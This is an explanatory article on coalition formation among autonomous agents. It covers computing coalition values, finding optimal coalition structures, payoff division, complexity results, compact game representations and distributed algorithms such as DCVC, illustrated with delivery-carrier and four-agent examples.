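# Coalition formation among autonomous agents: computing coalition values, choosing coalitions and dividing payoffs

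## The three tasks and a four-agent example

In coalition formation, independent decision-makers sort themselves into groups whose members then act together. Game theorists study it, as do computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots, often with different owners, share one environment. In both fields, an agent is anything that can act alone or join with others, such as a program, robot, firm or person. Agents join because a group can often do a job more efficiently than its members could separately, or do one that no member could do alone. The 2015 survey *Coalition Structure Generation*, by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, gives the examples of small power producers whose pooled output is easier to predict and buyers who order in bulk for a discount. Such groups usually form for a purpose and dissolve when that purpose no longer exists.

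Delivery firms can save by pooling their deliveries. British heavy goods vehicles use only 61% of their weight capacity and drive 30% of their distance empty, according to government figures cited in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Estimates of the saving from shared deliveries in earlier studies range from 4% to 46% of cost. The paper's worked example has three carriers with nine deliveries between them. If each carrier drives its own route, the total distance is 3.35, measured in units on a small map. If all three pool their deliveries, the total falls to 2.47, a saving of 0.88, or 26%. Carriers 1 and 2 could save 0.76 without the third, carriers 1 and 3 could save 0.24, and carriers 2 and 3 only 0.01.

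If all three carriers work together and split the saving equally, each gets 0.29, so carriers 1 and 2 would do better to drop carrier 3 and take 0.38 each. But if carriers 1 and 2 take 0.39 each and carrier 3 accepts 0.10, no pair can improve on its share by leaving, and the three keep the largest total saving. Which carriers join therefore depends on how the saving is divided. Both decisions depend on how much each possible group would save, and calculating that means solving a difficult routing problem for every group. Few companies share deliveries in practice, and Mak and colleagues regard computing a fair split as a key barrier.

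### Definitions

The agents are numbered from 1 to n. A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, including a set with only one agent. The set of all n agents is called the grand coalition. The characteristic function v gives each coalition C a number v(C), called its value, which is what its members can earn or save by acting together. In the delivery example the value was the saving, so a carrier on its own had value 0. In other settings the value is income, and a single agent may have a high value.

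The definition makes the strong assumption that v(C) depends only on who belongs to C, not on what outsiders do. This assumption would fail if two groups of carriers bid for the same customer. Economists call the effect of one coalition's formation on another's value an externality. In games with externalities, a coalition can have a different value for each way the remaining agents might group themselves.

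A second assumption is transferable utility, meaning that the members of a coalition can split its value in any way, as they could split money. *Computational Coalition Formation*, a textbook chapter by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, illustrates this with two agents who must choose between a joint action that brings them 5 and 1 and another that brings them 2 and 7. If neither can pay the other, the first agent prefers the first action and the second agent prefers the second, and comparing the totals (6 and 9) doesn't resolve the disagreement. If they can make payments, both prefer the second action, because the second agent can give the first 4, leaving them with 6 and 3, which is better for each than 5 and 1. A single number per coalition is then enough to describe what it can do. It would not be enough for co-authors of an academic paper, because a promotion at one university is no use to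 a colleague at another.

A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions that do not overlap, so that every agent belongs to exactly one. Its social welfare is the sum of the values of its coalitions:

V(CS) = Σ v(C), over all coalitions C in the structure CS.

### Where the three tasks come from

Game theorists had analysed coalitions for decades before researchers paid much attention to how a program would form one. Rahwan and colleagues trace the first algorithmic work in the multi-agent field to three papers from a 1993 European workshop on modelling autonomous agents. Shehory and Kraus's *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (printed in 1995) offered two algorithms that each formed coalitions and divided the payoff, and examined how much computation and communication each required. Steven Ketchpel wrote the second paper, and Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein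 wrote the third. All three papers assumed that every agent knew v. Ketchpel's *Forming Coalitions in the Face of Uncertain Rewards* (1994) dropped that assumption and described the problem as "two-fold", which meant finding the coalitions that will work together and then deciding what each agent receives.

The version that stuck has three parts. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, divided coalition formation into these activities:

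1. forming a coalition structure;
2. solving the optimization problem of each coalition, which means pooling the members' tasks and resources and finding the most profitable way to use them;
3. dividing the value of that solution among the members.

Later authors kept the three tasks but moved the second to the front and renamed it. *Algorithms for Coalition Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Rahwan, 2007) calls it coalitional value calculation and defines it as computing the value of every coalition that could form. For the carriers, this still means solving the routing problem that gives v(C). The new order makes sense because agents need the values to compare structures, but it makes the task much bigger, since they must also compute values for coalitions that will never form. The three tasks are usually called value calculation, structure generation and payoff division.

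Sandholm and colleagues warned that the tasks interact, since the coalition an agent wants to join depends on the share of the payoff it expects there, and they hoped for an eventual integrated theory. Most research has nonetheless addressed one task at a time. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) is about sharing out the value calculations, while *Subspace-Focused Search for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) presents a faster search for the structure with the highest social welfare. The tasks have changed less than the agents, which in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) are large language models, with a coalition's value based on its members' scores on benchmark tests.

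### Four agents, fifteen values

Rahwan and colleagues use a game with four agents that is small enough to check by hand. These are its values:

| One agent | Value | Two agents | Value | Three agents | Value | Four agents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 30 | {1,2} | 50 | {1,2,3} | 90 | {1,2,3,4} | 140 |
| {2} | 40 | {1,3} | 60 | {1,2,4} | 120 | | |
| {3} | 25 | {1,4} | 80 | {1,3,4} | 100 | | |
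| {4} | 45 | {2,3} | 55 | {2,3,4} | 115 | | |
| | | {2,4} | 70 | | | | |
| | | {3,4} | 80 | | | | |

In this game, value calculation means filling in the table. Structure generation means finding the division of the four agents into coalitions with the largest total value, or social welfare. The division into {1,4} and {2,3}, for instance, has social welfare 80 + 55 = 135. Payoff division means deciding how agents 1 and 4 would split their 80 and how agents 2 and 3 would split their 55.

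All fifteen values are positive, and the standard assumption in the literature is that no value is negative. When some values are negative, Sandholm and colleagues propose subtracting the lowest one from all of them, and they describe the rescaled game as strategically equivalent to the original. This is not quite right for choosing a structure, because it adds the same positive constant to every coalition's value, which favours structures with more coalitions. Suppose two agents are worth −3 each alone and −5 together. Merging is better, with a total of −5 rather than −6. Subtracting −5 from each value gives 2, 2 and 0, so staying apart is now better, with a total of 4 rather than 0. Adding 3 per member instead gives 0, 0 and 1, which keeps the ranking because every structure contains the same agents and so gains the same total.

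### How fast the numbers grow

Each agent is either in a coalition or out of it, so n agents have 2^n subsets and, excluding the empty set, 2^n − 1 coalitions, which is 15 for four agents. The number of coalition structures is the Bell number, which for four agents also happens to be 15: the grand coalition, four structures with a trio and a single agent, three with two pairs, six with one pair and two single agents, and one with four single agents.

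The coincidence ends there. To count structures in general, write Z(n, i) for the number of structures of n agents that have exactly i coalitions, and imagine the last agent arriving when the others have already grouped themselves. The newcomer can join any of i existing coalitions or start a new one, so

Z(n, i) = i · Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1),

with Z(n, 1) = Z(n, n) = 1. For four agents this gives 1, 7, 6 and 1, which add up to 15. Ten agents have 1,023 coalitions and 115,975 structures. Thirty agents have about 1.07 billion coalitions, a list that a computer can still hold, and about 8.5 × 10^23 structures. A machine that checked a billion structures a second would need some 27 million years for them.

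In 1999, Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing every structure at about 15 agents. Hardware has improved since then, but the same imaginary machine would need 14 hours for 20 agents and nearly 150 years for 25. Faster computers therefore raise the limit by very few agents, and any useful method has to avoid looking at most of the structures.

### When the second task is trivial

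In one large class of games nobody needs to search at all. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose value by merging:

v(C ∪ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D) for all coalitions C and D with no member in common.

Start from any coalition structure in such a game and merge two of its coalitions. The total cannot fall. Merge two more, and carry on until only the grand coalition is left. Its value is at least as high as that of the structure at the start, and since the start was arbitrary, the grand coalition is optimal. (Other structures may tie with it.)

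Superadditivity is a reasonable expectation because the two halves of a merged group could always ignore each other and do as well as they would apart. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (1994), consider postmen who can carry one another's letters. At worst, one postman with two bags walks the first round and then the second, covering the same distance as two postmen. Often he can walk less by delivering some letters on the way to others. Much of the early work assumed superadditivity for such reasons, which is why Sandholm and colleagues found in 1999 that structure generation had received so little attention.

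The four-agent game is not superadditive, because agents 1 and 2 earn 30 + 40 = 70 apart and only 50 together. Pairing agent 2 with agent 3 (55 against 65) or agent 4 (70 against 85) also lowers the total, though the other three pairs gain. The grand coalition earns 140, which is exactly what the four agents would earn separately and less than the 145 earned when {1,2,4} forms and agent 3 works alone. The game does have a weaker property that Elkind and colleagues call monotonicity, which means that adding a member never lowers a coalition's value. For example, agent 2 adds 20 to what agent 1 earns, but gives up the 40 it could earn alone.

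Agents 1 and 2 could form a coalition and still act separately, so if the coalition is worth less than the two agents apart, forming it must reduce what they can earn. Sandholm and colleagues mention communication, possible antitrust penalties, and the extra difficulty of planning for a larger group. Planning difficulty matters even for carriers, although a merged fleet with perfect planning never does worse than two separate fleets. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, studied routing with real data from five dispatch centres and found the problems too large for any agent to solve perfectly. When agents must pay for planning time, or have too little of it, two small groups with good routes can do better than one large group with a mediocre route. Whether a game is superadditive therefore depends partly on whether its values are based on the best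 plan that exists or on the plan the coalition can actually find and pay for.

### Who needs the third task

If one company owns all the lorries, its dispatcher wants the lowest total cost, and the plan doesn't depend on which depot's accounts show the saving. Agents with a shared goal like this need only value calculation and structure generation. Self-interested agents, such as independent carriers, also need payoff division, because each may leave if its share is too small.

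Self-interested agents cannot skip the second task and just bargain. Rahwan and colleagues point out that under the core, the best-known standard of stability, no division of payoffs is stable unless the coalition structure has the highest possible social welfare. The third task also remains when the game is superadditive. The three carriers save most by working together, but an equal split would have driven two of them off.

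### The vocabulary of difficulty

Results about the three tasks use terms from computational complexity, which describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. An exponential function such as 2^n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

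NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a coalition structure worth at least 145?" is in NP because such a structure is itself the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up the values of its coalitions. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.

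A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is whether a payoff division gives every coalition at least as much as it could earn by leaving, since a single coalition that could earn more proves the answer is "no". The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and as far as anyone knows, their "yes" answers have no short proofs in general. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, which can be much harder than finding one. Counting the coalitions of parties that hold a majority in a parliament can be this hard when parties have different numbers of seats, and payoffs that average over many coalitions tend to involve such counts.

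A running time of O(3^n) means at most some constant times 3^n steps once n is large. O*(3^n) also ignores polynomial factors, so an algorithm that takes n² · 3^n steps is still O*(3^n). The star notation is convenient for theory but can mislead in practice. With 20 agents, an ignored factor of n² multiplies the running time by 400, turning a minute into almost seven hours.

An oracle is an imaginary device that returns v(C) in one step. It lets theorists study structure generation separately from the work of value calculation. Sandholm and colleagues proved that even with an oracle, finding the optimal structure is NP-complete (strictly, the yes-or-no version is). The proof starts from set packing, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a family of sets contains q sets with no element in common. Treat the elements as agents, and let the oracle return 1 for each coalition in the family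 and 0 for every other. A coalition structure worth at least q then exists exactly when the family contains q such sets, because any agents left over can stay alone without lowering the total. A fast method for finding the optimal structure would therefore also solve set packing quickly.

The result is stated in terms of n, the number of agents. An algorithm that takes 3^n steps is exponential in n, but if the input is a list of all 2^n − 1 values, the number of steps is polynomial in the length of that list, at roughly its 1.6th power. By that measure the second task is tractable, and the obstacle is computing and storing the list.

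## Working out and recording what a coalition is worth

The values in the four-agent table were given. Usually each value has to be computed by solving a planning problem, like the carriers' routing problem. Sandholm and colleagues define a coalition's value as the money it receives from outside for completing tasks, minus the cost of the resources it uses.

Suppose two carriers share a depot and each has one delivery on the same road, carrier 1's 8 km away and carrier 2's 10 km away. They drive 16 + 20 = 36 km if they work separately. If they join, one lorry can make both deliveries in a 20 km round trip, which saves 16 km. If each customer pays 30 and each kilometre costs 1, then v({1}) = 14, v({2}) = 10 and v({1,2}) = 40, so the gain from joining is also 16.

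The gain from joining changes if carriers may turn down work. If the farther customer pays only 15, carrier 2 would lose 5 on the trip, so it declines the job and has value 0. The coalition accepts the job because driving on from 8 km to 10 km and back adds only 4 to its costs, and it earns 45 − 20 = 25. Carrier 1 earns 14 alone, so joining now gains 25 − 14 = 11. Even with two parcels on one road, the coalition's value depends on which jobs it takes.

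With more stops, the order of the visits matters too. A lorry that calls at 9 addresses and returns to its depot can take 181,440 different loops, and with 20 addresses there are about 1.2 × 10^18. A real fleet operator must also decide which lorry makes which delivery, within limits on load and driving time. This vehicle routing problem is NP-hard. Twenty carriers would have to solve it 1,048,575 times, once for each coalition, and the largest problem would include every carrier's deliveries.

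### Charging for the planning

Sandholm and Lesser put a price on this computing. Let r be the amount of computing that coalition C spends on its plan, cost(C, r) the cost of the plan it has found by then, and p the price of a unit of computing. The value of the coalition is then

v(C) = −min [cost(C, r) + p · r], with the minimum taken over all amounts r.

The minus sign appears because the tasks are obligatory in this model, so a coalition can only keep its costs down.

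Suppose the two carriers pay 1 each to plan alone and 20 to plan jointly. A planning cost of 20 is unrealistic for two stops on one road, but it can stand for a problem with hundreds of stops. The carriers now spend 36 + 2 = 38 apart and 20 + 20 = 40 together. Cooperation, which gained them 16 before planning costs, now loses them 2, so the coalition should not form.

A coalition can also stop planning early, which is why the formula takes a minimum. If 4 units' worth of planning gives a joint route of 25 km, the total is 29, or 9 less than the carriers spend apart, so they should join after all, even though the route is 5 km longer than necessary. Halving the price of computing also makes joining worthwhile, because the full joint plan then costs 20 + 10 = 30 in total, against 37 for the two separate plans.

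Sandholm and Lesser's main finding is that the best coalition structure and its stability depend strongly on the price of computing and on the algorithms' performance profiles, meaning how fast their plans improve as they run. Two groups of carriers with identical lorries and customers might therefore need different coalitions because they use different software. To use the formula, the carriers must know the profile beforehand. Otherwise they may have to spend the 20 on joint planning to find out that it isn't worth that much.

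Imperfect plans are a problem even when computing is free. In Mak and colleagues' three-carrier example, carriers 2 and 3 could save only 0.01 by pooling their deliveries. If their software returned a joint route 0.02 longer than the best one, that saving would look like a loss.

### Values that nobody knows in advance

A carrier with better software still won't know whether a new partner turns up on time. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2004), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, let agents learn such things from the coalitions they have already joined. Each agent has a type, which describes its abilities, and the other agents assign a probability to each type it might have. A coalition's value depends on its members' types, what they do together and chance. After each round, the members observe the result and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.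 Because these probabilities describe individual agents, one shared job also changes the expected value of every other coalition that includes the same partner.

Suppose carrier 2 is equally likely to be punctual or careless. A joint trip saves either 16 or nothing, and the probability that it saves 16 is 0.9 if carrier 2 is punctual and 0.3 if it is careless. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.6, and the expected saving is 9.6. After one success, the probability that carrier 2 is punctual rises to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the expected saving of the next trip rises to 12. After one failure instead, the probability falls to 0.125 and the expected saving to 6.

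Suppose another partner offers a guaranteed saving of 10 per trip. If carrier 1 looked only at the next trip, it would reject carrier 2. Over two trips it does better to try carrier 2 first, because it can switch to the safe partner after a failure. That plan is worth 9.6 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 20.8, compared with 20 for two trips with the safe partner.

An agent that planned perfectly in this way would do as well as possible on average, given its starting beliefs about the other agents and how they will behave. It might still not learn the true values, because if it starts out too pessimistic about a good partner, it may never try that partner. Perfect planning also means considering every possible sequence of coalitions and results, which is feasible only in very small cases, and the approximations that agents use instead aren't guaranteed to do as well.

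In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) study how well a learner can predict the values of coalitions from a random sample of other coalitions whose true values are known. They use the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned function is right for all but a fraction ε of coalitions drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

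The number of samples needed can be small. If the true game belongs to a known family of H games, a textbook result guarantees that any member of the family that fits (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε samples meets the standard. For a parliament of 20 parties in which a coalition wins if it has enough seats, there are fewer than 2^400 different games, so about 5,600 sampled coalitions out of more than a million are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

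Finding a game that fits the samples can still be hard. It is easy when a coalition's value is the sum of a weight for each pair of its members, because each sample is then a linear equation in the unknown weights. In a network flow game, each agent owns one pipe, and a coalition's value is the most its pipes can carry from a source to a destination. Balcan and colleagues show that no efficient learner exists for these games unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

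The guarantee is also rather poorly suited to structure generation. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, an ε of 0.05 still allows some 52,000 wrong values among the million coalitions of 20 agents. A search for the highest total tends to choose coalitions whose values are overestimated, so the share of wrong values among its choices can be much higher than 5%.

### Teams of language models

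A language-model agent costs money whenever it runs, and a second agent with the same skills may add little. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, builds both facts into the value of a team. For a task x, the value of coalition C before running costs is

V(C | x) = the expected value of Q − λ₂L − λ₃R − λ₄D,

where Q is the quality of the result, L the delay, R the risk of a false or unsafe output, and D the amount of duplicated work. The λ's are weights that the system's operator chooses. The net value then subtracts a price cᵢ for activating each member:

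U(C | x) = V(C | x) − Σ cᵢ, over all agents i in C.

Keeping the activation prices out of V avoids subtracting them twice. An extension of the model also charges for each communication channel between two agents. Five agents have 10 possible channels and so 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of channels to open, so Eslami leaves that choice to future work.

The system picks one team per task and leaves the other agents idle, which is simpler than dividing all agents into coalitions. Eslami's method starts with an empty team and repeatedly adds the agent that raises V the most, until the best remaining agent would add no more than its price. If it stops at two agents out of eight, it has evaluated 21 coalitions (8 + 7 + 6) instead of all 255.

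Eslami tested the method on 500 simulated tasks, with eight agents whose abilities varied over six skills. Each agent cost 0.05 to activate, and quality depended on how well the team's best member in each skill met the demands of the task. These were the average results:

| Method | Net value | Agents used | Share of the best possible net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate all eight agents | 0.262 | 8.00 | 38.8% |
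| Activate a random team | 0.453 | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Add one agent at a time | 0.671 | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Check every team | 0.675 | 1.97 | 100% |

The penalties for activating agents and duplicating work explain most of the first row. All eight agents incur 0.40 for activation and 0.16 for duplicated work, so their average quality must have been about 0.82. The small teams reached about 0.78. The six extra agents raised quality by about 0.04 but added more than ten times that in penalties. Eslami acknowledges that these settings favour small teams almost by construction.

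Two further tests are more informative. When Eslami gave certain pairs of agents a bonus for working together, the one-at-a-time method achieved as little as 66% of the best possible value, because it can miss agents that are valuable only together. For example, if a coder and a tester each have a price of 1 and produce nothing alone but 10 together, neither is worth adding first, so the method activates nobody. When Eslami added random errors to the estimated values, the method still achieved 79% of the best possible value at the highest error level, but the share of tasks on which it found the best team fell from 87.5% to 3.5%.

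These experiments used no language models. The simulation computes V from a formula, but a real system would have to run a team on many similar tasks to estimate a single value. The second test suggests that the quality of those estimates matters a good deal. Eslami proposes running trials on software engineering and question-answering tasks next.

### Formats for recording the values

Once the agents know the values, they need to store them. At eight bytes per value, a full list takes 8.6 gigabytes for 30 agents and 9 million gigabytes for 50. A compact representation is a much shorter description from which a computer can calculate any v(C) when needed.

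In one sense the carriers already have one. A list of depots, lorries and deliveries is short, and it determines the value of every coalition, but reading off a single value means solving a routing problem. A good format should be short and also quick to read. The best-known formats achieve this to different degrees:

| Format | What it stores | Numbers stored for n agents | Games it can express |
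|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph | A weight for each pair of agents | n(n − 1)/2 | Those in which only pairs matter |
| Weighted voting game | A weight for each agent and a quota | n + 1 | Some games with values 0 and 1 |
| Marginal contribution net | Rules, each with a number | One per rule, at worst 2^n − 1 | All |
| Synergy coalition groups | Single agents, and coalitions worth more than any split | From n to 2^n − 1 | All superadditive games |
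| Skill game | Each agent's skills, and a value for each set of skills | Up to 2^s for s skills | All |
| Agent types | A value for each mix of types | (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_T + 1) for T types | All |

**Weighted graphs.** Each agent is a point, each pair of agents has a weight, and v(C) is the sum of the weights between members of C. Thirty agents need 435 weights instead of about a billion values. Adding a weight for each single agent lets agents earn something alone, but the format still cannot express an effect that needs three agents at once. In the four-agent game, the values of single agents and pairs determine all the weights. The weight between agents 1 and 2 is −20, because they earn 50 together and 70 apart. The weight between agents 1 and 4 is 5, and between agents 2 and 4 it is −15. The graph therefore gives {1,2,4} a value of 30 + 40 + 45 − 20 + 5 − 15 = 85, but its true value is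 120.

**Weighted voting games.** A coalition has value 1 if its members' weights add up to at least the quota, and 0 otherwise. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a parliament with parties of 40, 30, 22 and 9 seats, where winning takes 51 votes. Any two of the three larger parties have a majority, so the party with 22 seats is as useful to a coalition as the one with 40, and the party with 9 never makes a difference. If the quota rises to 60, the parties with 30 and 22 seats together fall short, but they win if the smallest party joins them.

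These games belong to a larger class called simple games, in which every value is 0 or 1 and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Some simple games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. Suppose a coalition of agents 1 to 4 wins if it has at least one odd-numbered and one even-numbered member. Since {1,2} and {3,4} win, the four weights must add up to at least twice the quota. But {1,3} and {2,4} lose, so the same four weights must add up to less than twice the quota, which is impossible.

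Two voting games can together represent a game in which a coalition needs at least one odd-numbered agent and one even-numbered agent to win. One gives weight 1 to only the odd-numbered agents, the other gives weight 1 to only the even-numbered agents, and a coalition must meet a quota of 1 in both. Elkind and colleagues describe the European Union's decision rules as a combination of three voting games with 27 players. Every simple game can be described this way, using one voting game for each losing coalition. That voting game has a quota of 1 and gives weight 1 only to agents outside the losing coalition, so the losing coalition fails it and every winning coalition passes. However, there can be almost 2^n losing coalitions, and for some simple games even the smallest combination grows exponentially with n.

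**Marginal contribution nets.** Each rule has a condition on who is present and a number, and v(C) is the sum of the numbers whose conditions C meets. Consider three agents and these rules:

- a and b: 5
- b: 2
- a and not c: 3

The coalition {a,b} meets all three conditions, so v(ab) = 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. When c joins, the last rule no longer applies and v(abc) = 5 + 2 = 7. The other values are v(a) = 3, v(b) = 2, v(c) = 0, v(ac) = 0 and v(bc) = 2. Adding c never raises a coalition's value, and it lowers the value by 3 if a is a member.

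This format can express every game, because a rule can specify which agents are present and which are absent, and so apply to exactly one coalition. With one such rule per coalition, the net is as long as the full list. The format helps little when the values follow no pattern. Without "not" in its rules, the four-agent game needs fifteen of them, one for each coalition: four for the single agents, six for the pairs, and five corrections for the larger groups, such as "1 and 2 and 4: 35", which raises that group's value from 85 to 120.

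Richer conditions can shorten a net. For example, the odd-and-even game needs only the rule "(1 or 3) and (2 or 4): 1". Many results cover only basic nets, whose conditions use "and" to list which agents must be present or absent. Arbitrary conditions make some later calculations harder, including those for certain ways of dividing payoffs.

In a superadditive game, a coalition is worth at least as much as the best way of splitting it up. The **synergy coalition group** format stores the values of single agents and of coalitions worth strictly more than any split. Any other coalition's value equals that of its best split. Suppose three agents earn 1 each alone, agents 1 and 2 earn 5 together, the other two pairs earn 2 each, and all three agents earn 6. The format stores only four of the seven values, those of the three single agents and of agents 1 and 2 together, because 6 is 5 + 1 and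 each 2 is 1 + 1.

To find the value of an unlisted coalition, a computer must find the best way to divide its members into listed coalitions, which is NP-hard. This amounts to coalition structure generation for that coalition's members alone.

The format distorts the four-agent game because the game isn't superadditive. Of the coalitions with more than one agent, only {1,3}, {1,4} and {3,4} earn more than they would by splitting up, so the list would have seven entries, made up of these pairs and the four single agents. A computer would calculate 70 for {1,2} from these entries, but the table gives 50. The 70 is what agents 1 and 2 could earn if they remained free to work separately. This does no harm in structure generation, since a structure can always list the two agents separately, but the pair's original value is lost.

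In a **skill game**, each agent has a set of skills, and a coalition's value depends only on which skills its members have. With 20 agents and 5 skills, this means recording 32 values, one for each set of skills, instead of more than a million, one for each coalition. In another version, there are tasks that each need certain skills, and a coalition's value depends on which tasks it can complete. Suppose a chilled delivery needs a driver and a refrigerated trailer and pays 10, while a heavy delivery needs a driver and a crane and pays 6. Agent A can drive, B has the trailer, and C can drive and has a crane. Then {A,B} earns 10, {A,C} earns 6, and {B,C} earns 16, the same as all three together.

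A second driver adds nothing in this format, even if two drivers could finish in half the time. Giving each agent a unique skill removes this restriction and lets the format represent every game, but it also brings the number of skills up to n and the number of values back to 2^n.

**Agent types.** Some agents are interchangeable, such as lorries of the same model at the same depot. If agents of the same type always add the same amount to any given coalition, its value depends only on how many members of each type it has. Thirty agents, ten of each of three types, need 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 entries, including one for the empty coalition. The format can express every game, because each agent can have its own type, but it then needs an entry for every coalition.

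### Why no format is short for every game

Elkind and colleagues use a counting argument to point out that no format can be short for all games, or even for all simple games. If the number of agents, n, is even, we can make every coalition with more than n/2 members win, make every coalition with fewer lose, and choose freely which coalitions with exactly n/2 members win. Whatever we choose, adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so each set of choices gives a valid simple game. If there are m coalitions of size n/2, there are 2^m such games.

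Each game needs its own description, and only 2^m − 1 descriptions are shorter than m bits, so in any format at least one game needs m bits or more. For 20 agents, m is 184,756, and that many bits are easy to store. For 40 agents, m is about 138 billion, so even when each coalition either wins or loses, some game takes more than 17 gigabytes to record.

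## Sharing the value calculations among the agents

Twenty carriers must solve more than a million routing problems to value all their possible coalitions. They may have no computer that all of them trust with the whole job, and if one carrier's machine did everything, the other machines would sit idle. The carriers can split the work because each coalition's value can be computed without knowing the others, but they need a rule for who computes what.

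Under the simplest rule, each agent computes the value of every coalition it could join. Each agent belongs to half of the 2^n subsets of n agents, so the group does n × 2^(n − 1) calculations. For 25 agents, this is about 419 million calculations of 33.6 million different values, so more than nine-tenths of the calculations are repeats.

Vinyals and colleagues (2012), working on groups of electricity buyers, assigned the calculation of each coalition's value to its lowest-numbered member. No two agents compute the same value, but the shares are very unequal. With four agents, agent 1 computes eight values, agent 2 four, agent 3 two and agent 4 one. Agent 1 does about half the work however many agents there are.

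### Negotiated shares

Shehory and Kraus (1995), in *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents*, had the agents negotiate, and kept the method with small changes in their 1998 paper *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*. Each agent does the following:

1. It lists every permitted coalition that includes it.
2. It contacts another agent and commits to computing the values of some of the coalitions that include them both.
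3. It moves those coalitions from its list to its commitments, and the agent it contacted deletes them too.
4. It computes the values it has committed to, then returns to step 2 until it has nobody left to contact.

Each coalition's value is computed by one or more of its members, but an agent that commits to computing a value tells only the agent it has contacted. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that it will compute v({1,2,3}), agent 3 is not informed and may later commit to computing the same value.

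### Shares from a common list

Rahwan and Jennings (2007), in *An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents*, did away with the negotiation. In their method, called DCVC, each agent knows its own number and the total number of agents, and works out its share from these alone:

1. Take all coalitions of one size in a fixed order, from the highest-numbered agents to the lowest. For pairs of four agents, the order is {3,4}, {2,4}, {2,3}, {1,4}, {1,3}, {1,2}.
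2. Divide the number of coalitions by n and round down. Each agent takes a block of that length, starting with agent 1. Here the blocks have length one, so agent 1 takes {3,4} and agent 4 takes {1,4}.
3. Give out the remaining coalitions one at a time, continuing from the last agent that received an extra one. Agents 1 and 2 take {1,3} and {1,2}, so the next extra coalition, which is the grand coalition, goes to agent 3.
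4. Do the same for every other size.

No agent has to store the list, because each can work out its coalitions by counting. For example, agent 4 knows that its pair is the fourth. One pair starts with agent 3, two start with agent 2 and three start with agent 1, so the fourth pair is the first that starts with agent 1, which is {1,4}. For larger coalitions, an agent finds the remaining members by the same kind of counting, using numbers from Pascal's triangle. It finds the last coalition in its block this way and then works backwards, keeping one coalition in memory at a time.

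Rahwan and Jennings compared DCVC with the negotiated method in simulations of 10 to 25 agents, with coalitions of every size allowed. These are the results for 25 agents:

| | Negotiated shares | DCVC |
|---|---|---|
| Time to settle the shares | 108.72 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Memory per agent for storing coalitions | 67,108,864 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Repeated calculations | 383,229,848 | 0 |
| Gap between largest and smallest share | 85,817 | 1 |

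DCVC took under 0.02% of the time and 0.000006% of the memory. The memory figure counts only the four bytes that hold a single coalition. The program's other variables bring the total to about a kilobyte.

The negotiating agents did about 416.8 million calculations in total, including the repeated ones and the 33.6 million that were necessary. Without sharing, they would have done 419.4 million, so they exchanged more than a gigabyte of messages to save less than 1% of the work. Shehory and Kraus intended their method for coalitions of limited size, which keeps the lists short (25 agents have only 2,625 coalitions of up to three members). However, Rahwan and Jennings report that such limits leave DCVC's relative advantage broadly unchanged.

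With DCVC, the agents need no messages to decide who calculates which values, but they must still tell one another the results. If each of 25 agents sent all the values it calculated to the other 24, at eight bytes per value, they would send 6.4 gigabytes in total.

Agents with equal shares still do slightly different amounts of work, because some steps through the list change more coalition members than others. With seven agents, agent 2 needs 18 elementary operations to list its five coalitions of size four, while agent 6 needs only 12. Rahwan and Jennings therefore split each share into two blocks, of about 40% and 60%, taken from different parts of the list. With 31 agents, this cut the time between the first and last agents finishing their lists from 291 to 17 milliseconds.

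If some computers are faster than others, the agents can first time themselves on a standard task and send one another the results. An agent that takes 20 milliseconds then gets twice as many coalitions as one that takes 40. This version needs some messages and relies on honest timings, since an agent can get less work by claiming to be slow.

The agents may also have to recompute values when tasks change or when some of them are busy in a coalition. If they keep their old shares and skip every coalition with a busy member, the shares become uneven. In simulations with 30 agents, one of them busy, the largest share exceeded the smallest by about 4.4 million coalitions, and the average share was about 18 million. Running DCVC again for the available agents kept the difference at one coalition and took, on average, about 28% of the operations needed to search the old shares.

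### Shares from a circle

DCVC ignores who belongs to a coalition when it assigns the calculation of that coalition's value. With four agents, the basic version assigns nine of the fifteen calculations to agents outside the coalition, and each agent has to value the three-agent coalition that excludes it. Terry Payne and Luke Riley's *From Necklaces to Coalitions* presents N-DCA, which always assigns a coalition to one of its members and, like DCVC, needs no messages between agents.

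With agents 1 to 4 in a circle, each agent takes the coalition of itself alone, then itself and its next neighbour, then itself and its next two neighbours. Agent 1 gets {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and agent 4, whose next neighbour is agent 1, gets {4}, {4,1} and {4,1,2}. Each agent's coalitions are those of the agent before it, shifted one place around the circle. Together the agents cover twelve different coalitions, three each.

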